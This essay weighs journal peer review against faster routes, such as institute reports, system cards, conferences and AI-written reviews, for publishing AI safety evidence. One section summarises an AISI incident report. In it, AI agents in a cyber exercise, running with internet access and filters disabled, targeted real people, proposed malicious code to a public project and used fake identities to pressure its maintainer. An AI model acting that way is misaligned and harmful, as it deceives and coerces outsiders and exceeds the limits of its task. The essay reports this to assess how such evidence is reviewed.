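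The objection about data is the strongest of these, because outsiders can't fully check DeepSeek's denial about OpenAI's models without seeing the data it used. The objection about responsibility seems less fair, because courts and legislators will have to settle that question, and a paper about a training method can reasonably leave it to them.

*Nature*'s editorial *Bring us your LLMs* (2025) urged DeepSeek's competitors to follow the company's example. It described AI as an industry where "unverified claims and hype are all too often the norm". *Nature* has an interest in attracting such papers, but the R1 review supports its argument, because DeepSeek gave the referees explanations that it had left out of the preprint.

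Journal review is voluntary, so a company with something to hide can avoid it. When a company does submit, a dissatisfied referee can delay the paper but not the model's release. By the time *Nature* published the R1 paper, people had downloaded the model 10.9 million times from Hugging Face. Nobody can recall those copies, and the reviewed account of R1's safety came too late to affect its release.

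### How quickly do companies and governments decide?

A company usually decides whether to release a model within weeks of finishing it. Regulators can also act quickly. On 30 January 2025, ten days after DeepSeek released R1, Italy's data-protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. Even a study of R1 finished and submitted to *Science* on the model's release day would typically have come out in late September.

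Legislation is slower than journal review. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Four papers could have gone through *Science* one after another in that time. The complaint that journals are too slow for policy is fair for decisions about particular models, but much weaker for laws that take years to write. Even then, the papers legislators read may describe models that few people still use.

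Selective general-science journals such as *Science* also tend to publish findings that are new and interesting to scientists in many fields, whereas evidence on AI safety often has to be repetitive. Someone needs to run the same test on each new model and report the result, even if it surprises nobody. Hospital staff would want to know that GPT-5.6 still makes the same dangerous mistake as GPT-5.5, but an editor at *Nature* would probably take about a week to reject a paper that reported this.

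### What did the UK's AI Security Institute publish in a week?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests advanced models. On 28 July 2026, its security staff noticed data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. AISI published a blog post and a technical report on 4 August, according to *Cyber AI agents demonstrate unsanctioned deceptive activity* (2026), an article from the risk-intelligence company RANE.

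AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the cybersecurity exercise that produced the data. AISI was testing agents, AI models set up to work through a task over many steps without supervision. Each agent had to solve a challenge on a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. To see the most the models could do, it gave them open internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters.

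In ten of the runs, agents went beyond the exercise and targeted real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code for a public software project and created fake online identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

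Publishing quickly had practical value. AISI had ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, and it warned GitHub, the site where the agent had proposed the code, before going public. But other testers also needed to know, because open internet access and disabled filters had, according to AISI, been common practice in tests of this kind. If AISI had instead sent a paper to *Science* on 4 August and kept quiet until publication, the paper would typically have come out in April 2027. Other testers might have kept using the same risky set-up until then.

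AISI is frank about the weaknesses of its evidence, but a week wasn't long enough to address them. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible to solve within the rules. Agents also overstepped in some runs with the right instructions, so the faulty prompt can't explain all the overstepping. A referee would probably ask for new runs with a corrected prompt to find out how much it explains.

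The counts are also hard to interpret because the runs weren't independent. Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%). One agent left messages, accounts and other material on GitHub, and later agents found and used them. One bad run may therefore have led to others, and the usual statistical tests would overstate the evidence for a difference between the models.

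AISI's wording would probably have changed in review too. AISI refers to "potentially deceptive behaviours" in one passage but says outright elsewhere that the agent tried to deceive people. It also says it can't yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. DeepSeek toned down similar language about R1 after its referees commented on it. The press lost this caution even more easily. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* kept the word "potentially" in the article, but its headline had the phrase "a heap of deception".

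AISI is independent of Anthropic and OpenAI, but it was investigating and reporting on its own mistake. It had designed the exercise, chosen the settings and had no monitoring that could have stopped the agents as they acted. AISI planned an outside review by METR, the group behind the time-horizon measure, but the two were still working out its scope when the report came out. That review could add some of what a journal's referees would have. AISI could also send a fuller analysis to a journal, now that the people who needed the warning have it.

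### What do system cards leave out?

A system card is a developer's own account of a new model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Developers usually publish it on the day they launch the model, so no journal can match its speed. It can also include tests that outsiders can't run, such as tests of the model without its safeguards.

But the company picks the tests, runs most of them and writes up the results while it is preparing to sell the model. Some cards include findings from outside testers, but the company decides whom to invite and how much access to give them. Cards may also leave out the exact prompts, the number of attempts or the scoring rules. Companies have a good reason to withhold some details, such as test questions about making weapons, but readers can't easily tell whether a detail was left out for a good reason or because leaving it out suited the company.

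Companies have also launched models without a system card. OpenAI didn't publish one for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying it wasn't a frontier model. The model later gave misaligned answers about half the time after Betley and colleagues trained it on insecure code. A card might not have revealed this, since the behaviour appeared only after that further training. Still, the case suggests that companies can misjudge which models need a full safety report.

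### Which evidence belongs where?

The right outlet depends on how much a delay would cost and how much referees could improve the work.

| Evidence | Cost of a year's delay | What review adds | Sensible route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities and incidents | Very high, because the release decision has passed and others may repeat the mistake | Checks on the test and the interpretation | Institute report or system card, with outside review afterwards |
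| Demonstration of a behaviour | High if the authors keep it secret, low if they post a preprint | Better controls and tests of more models | Preprint, then a conference or journal |
| Mechanism | Usually low | Checks on proofs and other explanations | Preprint, then a journal |
| Effect on people | Moderate to high, because people move on to new products | Checks on a study that is expensive to repeat | Preprint, then a journal |

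A measurement of what the best model can do loses much of its value in a year, but journals could still help by reviewing the test instead of every result. Doctors can use a patient's blood test results without waiting for referees because the test itself has already been validated. An institute could have its cyber exercise reviewed once and then publish each new model's results within days, though it would have to update the exercise as models improved. Referees might have spotted the problem with AISI's internet access.

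A demonstration that a model can behave in a certain way doesn't go out of date, but people can't respond to it until they hear about it. If Betley and colleagues had withheld their finding of emergent misalignment until *Nature* published their paper, companies that let customers fine-tune their models would have had less reason to look for the effect.

Publication delay matters least for findings about mechanisms. For example, the delay did not make the proofs in the model collapse paper any less valid. Referees are well placed to check this kind of work, though nobody noticed a misprint in that paper's theory section before publication.

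Studies of people are the hardest case. While *Nature Medicine* was reviewing the Oxford study of medical advice, the public was already asking newer chatbots about their symptoms. But readers have a strong reason to want such a study checked, because another team can't quickly recruit more than a thousand people to replicate it. However, referees usually see the study after the data have been collected, when it is too late to fix the design.

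A Registered Report avoids this problem. Referees review the plan before the experiment starts, and the journal agrees to publish the result however it turns out. *Nature* has offered this format in a few fields since 2023. If the plan for an AI study gave a rule for choosing a model, such as "the most widely used chatbot on the first day of recruitment", much of the review would take place before the researchers chose one. They would start later, but the model would be newer when the results came out.

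### Have quicker forms of review worked?

Conferences have a good record on speed. ICML accepted its version of the emergent misalignment paper 258 days before *Nature* published the journal version, and work on semantic entropy also appeared at a conference first. In both cases, specialists could read a reviewed paper long before the general-science version came out.

Conference review can be inconsistent. In 2021, NeurIPS organisers gave 882 submissions to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 23% of them. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Conference acceptance is therefore limited evidence that a safety finding is sound, though *Nature* and *Science* may be no more consistent.

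Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) may be the best existing journal for studies that repeat earlier tests on newer models. Its referees ask whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested. TMLR doesn't require a paper to be novel or important, so it could accept a careful study showing that a newer model behaves much like the old one. Its main drawback for safety research is that few doctors or legislators read it.

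A journal devoted to alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) could offer similar speed and more specialised referees. But the field is small, and many qualified referees work with a paper's authors or for the company whose model the paper tests. The journal would therefore need strict rules on conflicts of interest, and it would take years to earn the reputation that brings *Nature* papers to ministers' attention.

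General journals can also publish quickly. Serge Horbach, a researcher who studies academic publishing, found that 14 medical journals roughly halved the time from submission to publication for coronavirus papers early in the pandemic. But papers published quickly can be badly flawed. *The Lancet* published a study of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, in coronavirus patients on 22 May 2020 and retracted it 13 days later, after three of its authors said they could no longer vouch for the data. Slower review might have missed the problem too, since referees rarely inspect raw data. Editors can't treat every AI paper as an emergency, so a fast track would help only if they reserved it for a few findings that affect an imminent decision.

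The International AI Safety Report takes a different approach by publishing short updates between full editions. About 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, assess the evidence for governments. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with updates in October and November 2025. Governments waited almost nine months for the first update and six weeks for the second. This is faster than a yearly report but still too slow for most release decisions.

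These updates can help a minister decide which findings to trust, but they summarise other people's work, including preprints and company documents. If a system card leaves out how many times the company ran a test, the experts can point that out but can't supply the number.

### Could AI-written reviews shorten the wait?

Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard found in 2026 that AI-written reviews beat human ones on every measure they used, according to Times Higher Education. They took 134 human reviews of 124 papers from rapidPeer, a service that pays academics to review drafts before authors submit them to journals, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus to write a competing review for each. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to judge the pairs, and it chose the AI-written review every time. Three former journal editors looked at ten randomly chosen pairs and preferred the AI-written review 87%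 of the time.

King helps to run rapidPeer and says he expected to find a good case for human reviewers, so the result went against his interests. But the human part of the test was tiny. If each editor judged all ten pairs, 87% means 26 of 30 judgements. Even if those judgements had been independent, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 70% to 95%, and they covered only ten pairs of reviews.

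More seriously, the political scientist Musgrave pointed out that the judges didn't see the papers. They could tell which review was clearer or more detailed, but not whether its criticisms were right. AI models also tend to prefer AI-written text, and the study didn't test whether the judges' preferences reflected style or substance. Musgrave gave the study to a newer Claude model, which raised several of the same objections. He was fairly satisfied with its review but still doesn't think machine judgement should replace human judgement.

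A better experiment would plant known errors in papers and count how many the human and AI reviewers caught. For AI safety papers, the errors could include a missing control group or a conclusion about AI in general that rests on one old model.

King and Worthington suggest that authors submit their paper with an AI review, based on the journal's official prompt, and a reply to that review. The editor could run a second AI review with private prompts and call in human referees only if necessary. King imagines a review process that takes a week and a half.

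At *Science*, the saving might be smaller than that suggests. If AI reviews cut the 64-day wait for a first decision after review to ten days, the typical time to publication would fall from about 246 days to 192, a little over a fifth. Authors would still need time for new experiments, and the journal would take another two months to publish the accepted paper. AI reviews could save more time if authors ran them before submission and fixed the problems they found.

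King and Worthington warn that AI reviewers may favour conventional ideas and make science more uniform. King also asks whether OpenAI and Anthropic should be "deciding what's good science". This is a particular concern for safety research, where a Claude model might have to review a paper on Claude's misbehaviour. An editor could use a competitor's model instead, but the competitor also has a commercial interest in the result. For these papers, at least, a journal would still need human referees who don't work for either company.
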